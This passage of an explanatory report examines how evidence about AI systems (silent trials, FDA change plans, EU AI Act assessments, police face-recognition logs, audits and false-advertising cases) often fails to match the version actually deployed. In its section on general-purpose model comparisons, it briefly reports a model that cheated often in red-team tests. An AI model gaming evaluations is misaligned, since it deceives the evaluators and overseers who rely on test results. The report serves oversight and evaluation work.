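Buyers can share the cost of a test. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, the US Department of Homeland Security used 575 volunteers to test 40 combinations of camera and software in its 2022 trials of face recognition. Only 17 correctly identified more than 95% of people in groups of two. An airport could not easily have organised these trials itself, and one group of volunteers produced results for every buyer of those products.

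Small buyers can also pool their data. Ten clinics with 23 ill patients each have 230 between them, enough to rule out a 5-point fall in average sensitivity. But the average can hide a clinic where the program does badly, just as the mammography result, which averaged three makes of scanner, can hide a make where it does badly. Each clinic should still look at its own cases, even though it has too few to reveal a small change.

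The most direct local test is a silent trial, in which the system runs on real cases as they arrive but decision-makers don't see its output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial at seven hospital organisations in Greater Manchester. In June and July 2024, version 2.1 of Annalise's chest X-ray software ran on 13,802 images of patients referred by family doctors. The hospitals planned to use the software to move suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue, and had to choose which of its 124 possible findings would trigger the move.

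About 1% of such patients have a lung cancer that is visible on the X-ray, so the silent trial probably included only about 138. Even with seven organisations, two months was too short to measure sensitivity well, and an average one of the seven would have needed almost two years to reach 22,300 patients. The researchers therefore measured sensitivity on older X-rays from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer, and used the silent trial to estimate false alarms. They compared three settings:

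| Findings that move an X-ray up the queue | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of X-rays prioritised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 90.0% | 10.8% |
| 32 | 95.9% | 79.1% | 21.6% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 62.7% | 37.9% |

Going from 18 findings to 32 would have caught about seven more cancers in those two months, with about 210 extra false alarms for each. Going from 32 to 41 would have caught about two more, with more than 1,100 extra false alarms for each. The hospitals chose 32. They could not have made this choice from any published accuracy figure, because it depends on how many X-rays their own radiologists can read quickly.

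The software's sensitivity to lung cancer in general is probably lower than the reported figures, because Bramley and colleagues included a cancer only if the original radiologist had reported an abnormality. The study therefore did not test whether the software finds cancers that radiologists miss. Some authors were employees of Annalise or of Sectra, whose platform ran the software. But the team has made its spreadsheet for comparing settings freely available, which should make the next hospital's trial cheaper.

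A silent trial can also reveal a complete failure. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a program that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on the researchers' original data but 0.50, no better than guessing, in the silent trial of 523 kidney records from 150 patients. The program flagged every kidney in the trial as obstructed.

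The new patients were younger and more of their blocked kidneys were on the right side, so the researchers first adjusted the model for age and side. This raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause of the poor performance was the image format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and the AUC rose to 0.85 after the researchers converted the new images to JPEG. They then retrained the model, and it reached 0.91 in a second silent trial with new data. The second trial is better evidence that the repair worked, because the researchers had used the first trial's data to find the fault.

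A small clinic could have caught this failure quickly. In the original test, the program wrongly flagged 31% of unobstructed kidneys. At that rate, the chance of it flagging ten unobstructed kidneys in a row, from ten different infants, was about 1 in 120,000. A buyer that can't collect 223 ill patients should still run a short silent trial, because a few dozen cases are enough to expose a broken connection or a badly wrong threshold.

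*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published examples from 2015 to 2025 but no formal guidelines for running these trials. Most papers reported measures such as the AUC, but far fewer described checking the program's outputs against the patients' real diagnoses on site. An international project, CANAIRI, is now writing guidance, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. The project's leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools.

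Even a well-run silent trial can't measure how staff will respond to the system, because they don't see its output. A hospital that has finished one still needs to introduce the software gradually and check whether doctors act on correct alerts and ignore false ones.

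## Rules that tie approval to the exact system

Hospitals usually run silent trials by choice, but for some AI systems the law requires evidence before a company can sell them or a public body can use them. An update can make that evidence obsolete. A rule that keeps an approval tied to the system in use has to specify which system the approval covers, who tests it and which changes require a new test.

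### FDA change plans for medical devices

A US company that makes a significant change to a cleared device normally needs a new clearance. Since 2022 it has had an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, how the company will develop, test and release them, and what effects they may have. The company can then make those changes without separate authorisation (Foley, *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*). Other changes can still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

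An early example is Caption Guidance, which shows medical staff how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 through the De Novo route, with a plan for later modifications. Under such a plan, the FDA approves in advance how the company will test changes, and the company then runs the tests itself. A hospital with an updated version therefore can't assume that the accuracy figures in the FDA's original summary describe its software. It should ask the company which version it has and how that version performed.

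Updates can also reduce accuracy gradually. Suppose a program catches 90% of cancers, and its plan accepts any update that lowers this rate by no more than 2 percentage points from the previous version. After five updates the program could catch only 80%, although every update passed. If the plan instead compared each update with the version the FDA cleared, the rate could not fall below 88%.

US law prevents unreviewed updates from becoming the baseline for new products. If a company seeks 510(k) clearance by comparing its product with a device that has a change plan, it must use the version the FDA cleared, not one the maker later modified under the plan.

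### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. These include systems for hiring, education and law enforcement, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. Before selling one, the provider will need a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

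These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July, postponed them to the dates below. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who carries out the assessment:

| Type of system | Duties apply from | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition and other listed biometric uses | 2 December 2027 | The provider, if it fully applies official standards; otherwise an outside body |
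| Other listed uses, such as hiring and education | 2 December 2027 | The provider |
| AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Whoever assesses the product under existing law |

When a police or immigration system needs an outside assessment, a public supervisory authority carries it out. Makers of regulated products do not always need one. According to the amending law's introduction, in the version published by the Council of the EU (2026), they can still rely on official standards instead where the law for their product allows it.

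A provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified and assessed in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

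*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis by the think tank CERRE, gives the example of a hiring software vendor that replaces the underlying language model with a newer version, which significantly changes the software's accuracy. The replacement may not be a substantial modification if the first assessment anticipated it, so a provider can define that assessment broadly to avoid later ones. This is reasonable if the provider tested a range of models or set limits that every replacement must meet, but a vague sentence about future upgrades would allow one model's results to be used as evidence for another. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

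A new assessment can still include old results, because EU product guidance does not require companies to repeat tests on aspects that a modification did not affect. However, someone has to show that those aspects are unaffected. In a hiring tool, a new report layout might not change any outputs, but a new language model could change almost all of them.

An update can also affect systems that nobody modified. CERRE describes a hospital where one program estimates surgical risk and another uses that estimate to decide when to alert ward staff. The first program's maker improves its accuracy for elderly patients under a plan agreed in advance. The second program then receives risk scores distributed differently from those it was tested on, so its alerts may get worse. Neither program has necessarily undergone a substantial modification, so the hospital would have to test the two together.

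A buyer who modifies a system can become its legal provider, with a provider's duties. The amended Act then requires the original provider to give the buyer technical documents, information about known weaknesses and access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one.

Many older systems will stay outside these rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that if a provider lawfully sells one unit before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model as long as the design doesn't change. A company could therefore buy a hiring system in 2030 that has never had a conformity assessment. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also notes. Until then, the rule gives providers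 a reason to keep an old design, even when a newer one would be safer.

### When one general-purpose model can stand in for another

The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, which other companies build into their products. Developers can use a voluntary code to show that they comply. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

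This chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a developer to assess risks such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control before releasing a model. The developer must also run lighter tests at points it chooses in advance, for example after a certain amount of training or when the model gets new tools. If a change seriously undermines its earlier conclusion that the risks are acceptable, it must repeat the assessment, except for any parts that still hold.

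The code also has a formal procedure for relying on another model's evidence. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, for one risk at a time, if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
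3. The developer knows of no difference in design, behaviour, tools or safeguards that would materially raise the risk, and has no other reason to think it is higher.

The reference model must have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards. The code treats this second condition as met for the developer's own models. For a rival's model, the developer would need information that companies rarely share, so a good score on a public leaderboard is not enough.

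A developer that meets these conditions can skip the independent outside evaluation that the code otherwise requires, and does not have to publish a summary of its risk report. The public may therefore see less evidence about the new model when its approval depends on a comparison.

This procedure is stricter in one respect than 510(k) clearance, which allows chains like BriefCase's. The code requires a newer reference model to have completed the full process, which appears to rule out long chains of models that each skipped part of it. The rule is weaker for reference models released before July 2025, which are exempt from this requirement and whose developers may never have assessed them in this way.

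The second condition works best for risks that grow with capability. A model with less knowledge of biology than a safe reference model will probably be less help to someone making a weapon. But capability scores are a poor guide to behaviour. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, scored high on the Intelligence Index but cheated often in Gray Swan's tests. A developer that relied on quick capability tests could miss such a difference in behaviour, and the third condition covers only differences the developer knows about or has reason to suspect.

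The code's full evaluations handle mismatched settings better. Developers must test a model with tools and software equivalent to those they expect people to use. They must also try hard enough to bring out the abilities a determined attacker could. Where appropriate, evaluators get a version with the fewest safeguards, because refusals in the released version might hide a dangerous ability.

### California and New York

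California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires disclosure, not approval. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a report on matters such as intended uses and restrictions when they release a new model above this threshold or a substantially modified version of one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

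Large developers decide for themselves when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report, but they must publish their criteria. Those criteria would largely determine whether a model like GPT-5.4 Pro, whose system card covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking, needed separate results. The law does not require outside testing of each version, and a developer could report results from an earlier checkpoint and still satisfy a reader who checks only that a report exists.

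New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's approach and requires similar reports for new and substantially modified models. Both laws focus on catastrophic harm, so neither gives a business much evidence about whether a model will do a particular job well.

### US agencies and British police

A White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, requires US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The testing must reflect the results the agency expects in practice.

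If an agency can't inspect the model, it can send test cases to the service and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results. The first method tests the service the agency receives. With the second, the vendor could use a different version or better settings, so the agency should repeat some of the cases itself. Agencies' chief AI officers can also waive the requirements in some circumstances.

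The duty applies to a particular use, which matters when agencies share software. For Mobile Fortify, a Customs and Border Protection test could be adequate for immigration agents if it covered searches of the same databases and phone pictures taken during street encounters.

In Britain, a police force's main duty to check for bias comes from equality law. In the 2020 South Wales case, the Court of Appeal held that a force can't delegate this duty to its supplier, even if the supplier keeps its data secret. The force has to satisfy itself, directly or through independent checks, that the software does not have an unacceptable bias. The College of Policing also suggests a limit on false alerts in its guidance.

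Neither requires a regulator to approve each software version. Police forces carry out their own equality assessments, so Kent's could repeat a threshold meant for another supplier's software. The Home Office's planned law could close this gap, but its effect will depend on whether forces must report the software version, threshold and camera they use, and whether changing any of these leads to a new test.

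### What disclosure standards would reveal

People can spot a mismatch only if the evidence identifies the tested system. Gringras and Salahshoor proposed a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for research papers that test language models:

| Subject | What researchers would report |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider and means of access, dates of the test |
| Comparison | Model tier and reason for choosing it, the kind of claim, any other models compared |
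| Settings | Reasoning on or off, reasoning effort, tools, surrounding software, prompts |
| Results | Randomness settings and number of runs, whether the conclusions match the evidence |

A buyer could fill in the same items for the system it plans to use and compare the two lists. The item on the kind of claim covers model tiers. A paper that tests the small model gpt-5.4-mini would fail this item if it claimed to describe the best AI available, but could pass if it claimed to describe a model in ordinary use.

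Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject papers that leave out the exact version, the kind of claim or whether reasoning was on. Reporting all three would take about two sentences in a typical paper. The separate specification for journals requires only the version and the test date, and the researchers have not yet reconciled the two rules.

The date should be among the required items because companies can change a service without changing the model's name, and the date helps a reader work out which system answered. The three-item rule also leaves out tools and surrounding software, so a paper about GPT-6 Astra could satisfy it without naming the harness used to produce the model's score. For studies of AI agents, the harness is at least as important as whether reasoning was on.

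Medicine has several related standards. TRIPOD-LLM, which has 19 main items and 50 sub-items, covers language models in clinical prediction. STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, and CONSORT-AI covers clinical trials. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that none of them fits the most common kind of study, in which researchers give an existing language model a practical task and score the answers.

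A checklist can't show that the reported details are true, and VERSIO-AI is a proposal for researchers, so companies can ignore it in their advertising. Voluntary disclosure has also been declining. Gringras and Salahshoor cite Stanford's AI Index, which reports that model developers' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40. Journals and public buyers could reverse this decline in the evidence they receive by refusing results that don't identify the tested system.

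### The case against testing every version

The most serious objection is that testing can delay a safety fix. The EU code lists at least 20 business days as appropriate for most of its evaluations, but OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days. A company can start testing before release, but only once it has written the fix.

Suppose a fault causes 10 harmful errors a day. Waiting 28 days for a full test would allow 280 more. Releasing the fix at once carries perhaps a 5% chance of introducing a new fault that causes 100 errors a day until the test finds it 28 days later. The expected number of errors is 0.05 × 2,800, or 140, so releasing first is better. If the chance of a new fault were above 10%, waiting would be better. A company that can quickly restore the old version has an even stronger case for releasing early.

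Testing also costs small companies a larger share of their revenue. If a test costs £100,000 and a company releases four versions a year, it spends £400,000, which is 20% of revenue for a company with sales of £2 million and 0.04% for one with sales of £1 billion. The EU offers smaller firms simpler paperwork, and California reserves its heaviest duties for large developers. Simpler paperwork is sensible, but a missed cancer is as dangerous to a patient whether the software's maker is large or small. Shared test sets and public funding would help small firms without lowering the standard.

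Even large buyers find it hard to test every candidate. In *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, Hudson (2026), a researcher at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, points out that a bank must complete security, legal and supplier checks before it can test a model on internal data. Hudson's dataset contains 288 models. As an alternative to testing them all, Hudson combines 452 public benchmarks into ratings for particular kinds of banking work, but accepts that these ratings don't replace internal evaluation. Once public results have narrowed the field, the bank needs to test only the few models it might use.

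The third objection is that companies will prepare for the test instead of improving the product. Training on leaderboard data more than doubled a model's win rate on ArenaHard but did little to improve its scores on other tests. Frequent retesting makes such preparation easier if the questions stay the same. Retesting also gives a poor system more chances to pass by luck. If a substandard version has a 5% chance of passing and a company submits ten of them, the chance that at least one passes is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

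Testers can reduce both problems by using fresh, private cases and recording every attempt. The EU code helps protect these cases by barring developers from storing or analysing the questions and answers from outside evaluators' tests without the evaluators' express permission. Private tests are harder for the public to check, so someone independent should be able to inspect them.

### Matching the test to the change

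All three objections are strongest against a rule that requires the same full test after every change. Regulators and buyers could instead require more testing for changes that are likelier to affect results:

| Change | Test |
|---|---|
| New screen layout or other change that should not affect outputs | Run saved cases and confirm that the outputs match |
| Planned update within agreed limits | Run the old and new versions on the same fresh cases, and compare results by group and site |
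| New underlying model, camera or set of tools | Test the complete system again for every affected use |
| New purpose or kind of user | Carry out a new full assessment |
| Urgent safety fix | Check for obvious faults, release it, then complete the usual test by a fixed deadline |

A new threshold can be one of the easiest changes to test. If the tester kept the similarity or risk scores from the last test and nothing else has changed, they can recalculate the errors at the new threshold without collecting more cases.

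Companies would like to call every change minor, which is the weak point of such a scheme. The system's outputs are better evidence than the company's description of the change. If a tester runs the old and new versions on 300 representative cases and no decision changes, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of decisions would change in similar use. That may be enough for a tool that sorts emails. A company that processes a million invoices could still see almost 10,000 different decisions, so it would need a larger sample.

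Each comparison should be with the last fully tested version, so that small losses can't build up unnoticed. Buyers also need to know about every update, including those the maker considers minor, because only buyers know which other systems depend on the output. The hospital in CERRE's example could then run its two programs together on recent patients and adjust the ward alerts before relying on the new risk scores.

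## Checks after deployment, contracts and penalties for false claims

Even a buyer that retests after every update can miss problems that develop in daily use, such as a camera that slips out of position or a change in the patients a hospital treats. Logs, follow-up studies and audits can catch some of these. Contracts and penalties make false or unsupported claims expensive for the seller.

### What a police log reveals

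The London Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists each deployment of live facial recognition with its watchlist size, lowest threshold, true and false alerts, outcomes and an estimate of the number of faces scanned. In the first four deployments it lists, all in January, the system scanned about 61,000 faces and raised 33 alerts. The force counted all 33 as correct, though one was unconfirmed. It made 15 arrests and took no action in 14 cases.

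The threshold column matters because forces can change the setting themselves. Biometric Update's *Met Police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation* reported in 2024 that no law or formal policy required a particular threshold. Its *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that police can lower the threshold without a judge's approval, although South Wales Police requires "a full rationale". When the National Physical Laboratory tested the NEC algorithm the Met uses, it found no false positives at 0.64, but at 0.58 and 0.56 the software wrongly matched Black people more often than others. All four January deployments used 0.64. If the Met dropped to 0.58 for a day, anyone who read the log could see that the 0.64 result no longer applied.

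Logs of false alerts can also show an imbalance that a low overall rate hides. In an annual report, the Metropolitan Police counted ten false alerts among more than three million faces, and eight of the ten involved Black people (BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*). The force said that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. The sample is small, but the second claim is hard to accept unless close to half the people scanned were Black. If 40% were Black, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve Black people by chance about 1% of the time. If 20% were, this would happen less than once in 10,000 times.

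The log doesn't give the ethnicity of the people scanned, so readers can't check the force's claim. Even a significant result would not prove the algorithm was at fault. A false alert requires a similar face on the watchlist, so a watchlist with many Black people on it would probably produce more false alerts for Black passers-by.

### Finding the cases a system missed

The log doesn't record wanted people who walked past without an alert. Counting them requires a seeded test, such as the one Cambridge researchers ran in Essex with actors on the watchlist.

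A force could run a much smaller version every month, for example by sending 20 volunteers past the cameras and investigating if the system recognises fewer than 15. A system that recognises 89% of people, the rate the laboratory measured for the Essex software, would fail about 2% of the time, while one that recognises half would fail about 98% of the time. Smaller declines are harder to spot, and a fall to 80% would trigger an investigation in only about one month in five.

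Hospitals can find missed cases more easily, because many patients the software misses are diagnosed anyway. University of Michigan researchers used their own hospital's records to find that Epic's first sepsis model had missed 67% of cases. They could not have learned this by counting alerts. Michigan Medicine reported that sepsis alerts spiked at 24 US hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, but such a spike can mean that patients are sicker, that the model is making more mistakes, or both.

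Follow-up takes longer for diseases that develop slowly. The British study of Google's mammography system counted cancers that appeared over 39 months. A hospital that waits that long to learn what its software misses may be using a newer version by then. It also needs a faster check, such as testing each new version on stored scans from patients with known outcomes.

### Limits that stop a system

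Monitoring helps only if somebody acts on the results, and a limit set in advance makes that more likely. Suppose a police force normally gets one false alert every two months and agrees to suspend the system if it gets three in one month. If false alerts are independent, a system working normally would be suspended in about 1.4% of months, or roughly once in six years. If a fault made false alerts ten times as frequent, the system would have an 88% chance of being suspended in the first month. If the fault only doubled them, suspension would take about a year on average.

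If the rule limits only false alerts, the force can comply by raising its threshold until they disappear, even if the system then misses most of the people on the watchlist. The rule therefore also needs a minimum recognition rate, measured with seeded tests.

Without an agreed limit, a system's users can argue that its usefulness matters more than an unwelcome result. Wilding and Boffey described how police forces successfully lobbied to return to the biased setting for searches of the Police National Database. With a written limit, the forces could still have lobbied, but police chiefs would have had to justify breaking it.

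### What the ICO's audits found

The ICO has audited five police forces' use of face recognition. Its first audit covered South Wales and Gwent. According to the ICO's *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025), the auditors read policies, interviewed staff, inspected records and watched demonstrations. They gave both live and retrospective face recognition the highest rating for data protection and made 17 recommendations. The main ones concerned how the forces documented data retention periods, how often they reviewed their policies, and version control of documents.

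Such an audit can't be expected to find a biased algorithm, because it is a review of governance and the use of personal information "rather than a detailed assessment of the technology" (ICO, 2025). Three months after the first audit came out, the ICO learned of the bias in the national database software, which the Home Office says all police forces use. The audit summary doesn't mention the national database, so the auditors may have examined only the two forces' own systems.

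A test of the software revealed the bias. The Home Office commissioned the test in winter 2023, about two years after it upgraded the database's face recognition. Police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, said there was no evidence that the bias had harmed anyone in an individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design" (DIGIT).

The Essex audit did not uncover the force's problems either. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) acknowledges that Essex had already paused its deployments. The audit's main contribution was to make the pause public, almost seven months after the last deployment.

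In August 2026 the ICO published its overall findings. Winson's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the ICO had made 107 recommendations to the five forces, which accepted all of them at least in part. The ICO wanted clearer senior responsibility, better training and records, and checks that the systems were accurate and fair. Compliance was better for live than for retrospective face recognition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. The number of recommendations is a poor measure of success, because a missing date on a policy counts the same as a missing accuracy check.

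Document control bears directly on proxy evidence. An auditor could catch an error like Kent's borrowed threshold in an afternoon by asking which version the force runs and which version each cited test covered. The ICO could add these questions to its audits without testing any software itself.

### What a contract can secure

A buyer can also make the supplier responsible for accuracy, but suppliers often have reasons to refuse. In a 2015 agreement in San Diego, the face recognition company FaceFirst disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. A buyer who accepts such a clause will struggle to hold the supplier to its advertised figures if the system performs badly.

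Accuracy depends on cameras, lighting and watchlist photographs that suppliers don't control, so it would be reckless for them to promise that their software will recognise 89% of people everywhere. They can much more reasonably promise that rate at a named site, with named cameras and a fixed threshold, and the buyer can test it before paying.

Suppose a contract promises 89% recognition, and the buyer tests the system by sending 100 known people past its own cameras. The system passes if it recognises at least 83 of them. A system that achieves 89% has about a 98% chance of passing, while one that achieves 75% has about a 4% chance. If failure costs the supplier £50,000, the expected penalty is about £1,200 for the better system and £48,000 for the worse one. A supplier that knows its product is weak would probably refuse the clause, so a refusal would give the buyer some evidence of weakness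 before any testing.

An acceptance test covers only the software installed on the day of the test. To keep the result relevant, the contract would also have to name the version and settings, require notice of every change, and let the buyer stay on the old version until it has tested the new one. If the service runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier has to pay to keep the old version available, so a fixed period, such as 60 days, is easier to negotiate than an open-ended right. Urgent security fixes would need an exception.

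Small buyers may have too little bargaining power to get these terms. They could adopt a common contract and negotiate as a group, since a supplier willing to lose one town council as a customer may not be willing to lose 50. But even a good contract gives no remedy to a person the system wrongly identifies, who would need a separate legal claim.

### Formularies and staged evidence in hospitals

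Hospitals already use a formulary, a list of drugs that a committee has reviewed, to control what their doctors can prescribe. Abulibdeh and colleagues, who counted the trials behind 1,357 AI devices, suggest the same approach for AI. A hospital would approve a tool only after checking it against local standards, and would then track its performance, according to epocrates' *AI medical device clearance skips outcomes data* (2026).

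Their count also shows why a local committee would have a lot of work. Only 27% of the registered trials reported any results for subgroups, and only three reported race or ethnicity. Nearly all excluded children, so a children's hospital would find almost no trial evidence about its own patients, whichever product it chose. Pregnant patients were ineligible for 42% of the heart trials and 33% of the radiology trials, though these percentages come from very few trials (probably five of 12 and one of three).

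A formulary could also prevent some of the mismatches described in earlier sections. A committee that recorded the approved version, scanner and threshold for each tool would notice when a department installed an update, or used a mammography program on a make of scanner that was rare in the program's training data. This would take staff time that small hospitals may not have. A hospital that considered 25 tools a year, at 80 hours per review, would need about one full-time reviewer. Several hospitals could share a technical review, but each would still need to check the tool on its own equipment and patients.

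For the longer term, Abulibdeh and colleagues want the FDA to require evidence in stages, as it does for drugs:

1. Before clearance, the company tests the device on stored data from representative patients.
2. Around the time of clearance, researchers study it prospectively in normal clinical work.
3. After clearance, several hospitals run trials that measure patient outcomes.

The first stage would address the problem of unsuitable test patients, and the second would show whether staff respond well to the output. The third is the hardest to enforce, because the company is already selling the product and a disappointing trial could only hurt its sales. The FDA could make the clearance expire unless the company submits results by a deadline. It would also have to decide which later versions the trial covers, or a company could finish a trial of version 1 and use the results indefinitely to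 sell version 6.

Neither proposal has a track record like those of the database test and the Michigan study. The formulary is easier to try because a hospital can start without waiting for the FDA or Congress. The hospital could publish how many tools it rejected, how many it later withdrew and why, so that others could judge whether the reviews were worth the cost.

### IntelliVision and Rite Aid

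Regulators can punish a company for false claims about its product. In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against IntelliVision, which had advertised its face recognition as having one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and "zero gender or racial bias". The agency alleged that the company had no evidence for either claim and had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions of faces it advertised (Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*). The company had created variants of those images for further training, according to The Record.

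Biometric Update noted that NIST's results also undermined the accuracy claims. A careful buyer could therefore have checked those claims, but many of the people affected could not, because IntelliVision's software is a component of other products, including home security systems (Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Consent Order Against IntelliVision for False or Misleading Claims*). A homeowner who buys such a system may never learn who made its face recognition software.

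Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025) reports that the FTC issued its final order in mid-January 2025. The commissioners approved it 5–0. The order forbids IntelliVision from misrepresenting its software's accuracy, its performance across genders, ethnicities and skin tones, or its ability to detect a photo held up to the camera. According to the FTC, the company can make claims about effectiveness or bias only if it has and relies on "competent and reliable testing of the technology."

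This condition could restrict proxy evidence, depending on what "the technology" means. If it means the version on sale, IntelliVision can't advertise a new release using a test of an earlier one, but if it means the product line, one good test could support years of advertising. The narrower reading fits the order's purpose better, since customers naturally assume an accuracy figure describes the product on offer.

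The FTC's earlier face recognition case was against a user of the technology, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which used it to look for shoplifters from 2012 to 2020. False matches led staff to confront customers and, in one case, search an 11-year-old girl. The FTC banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years. The FTC cited poor safeguards before deployment and higher false positive rates in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Poor photographs and badly trained staff contributed to the errors.

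The ban came in December 2023, about three years after Rite Aid stopped using the system. It may deter other retailers, but it came too late to help the customers Rite Aid had accused. The company could have found the pattern itself by recording which alerts were false and comparing its stores every month.

### Pieces Technologies and the one-in-100,000 claim

Texas reached a settlement in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of patients' records. At least four major Texas hospitals used the software. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that the model presents as fact. The state's attorney general alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and that it may have broken the state's consumer protection law (Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are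 on AI*).

A rate that low is very hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. At five minutes per summary, this would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. A buyer who sees such a figure should ask how many outputs the company checked and who checked them.

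It is also unclear whether the rate is per summary or per statement. Pieces had announced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. If the rate is per summary, 5.4 million summaries would contain at most 54 severe hallucinations. If it is per statement and each summary has 50 statements, they could contain up to 2,700.

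To address this ambiguity, the settlement requires Pieces either to disclose clearly how it defines the metrics in its advertising (Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*) or, as Kelley Drye explains, to have an outside auditor substantiate its claims. Disclosure is much cheaper, but an audit would be more useful to a hospital because a clearly defined metric can still be reported inaccurately.

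Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024). Pieces denied any wrongdoing and maintained that it had reported its hallucination rate accurately, and the settlement doesn't establish what the software's error rate was. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the agreement lasts five years and that the attorney general can rescind it on request after one.

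### Comparing the checks

The checks differ in cost and speed, and each detects a different kind of mismatch:

| Check | Cost | Speed | Mismatch it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment log | Low | Days | Changed threshold or watchlist, more false alerts |
| Seeded test | Moderate | Days | Wanted people missed with local cameras |
| Follow-up of patients | Moderate to high | Months to years | Illness missed among local patients |
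| Data protection audit | Moderate | Months | Assessments that describe other software |
| Acceptance test | Moderate | Before payment | Product worse than the contract promises |
| Hospital formulary | Moderate, recurring | Before use, then continuous | Evidence from another version, scanner or patient group |
| Outcome trial | Very high | Years | Accurate software that doesn't help patients |
| Action by a regulator | High | Often years | False or unsupported advertising |

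Penalties for false claims don't cover a common form of proxy evidence, in which the buyer applies a seller's true figure to something else. Customs and Border Protection cited a real NIST result for NEC-3 while running an older algorithm. No rule against false advertising by NEC would have prevented that, but a better log might have. The Metropolitan Police's log doesn't give the software version, and adding it would take almost no effort. Readers could then check whether the laboratory's results still apply to the software in use.
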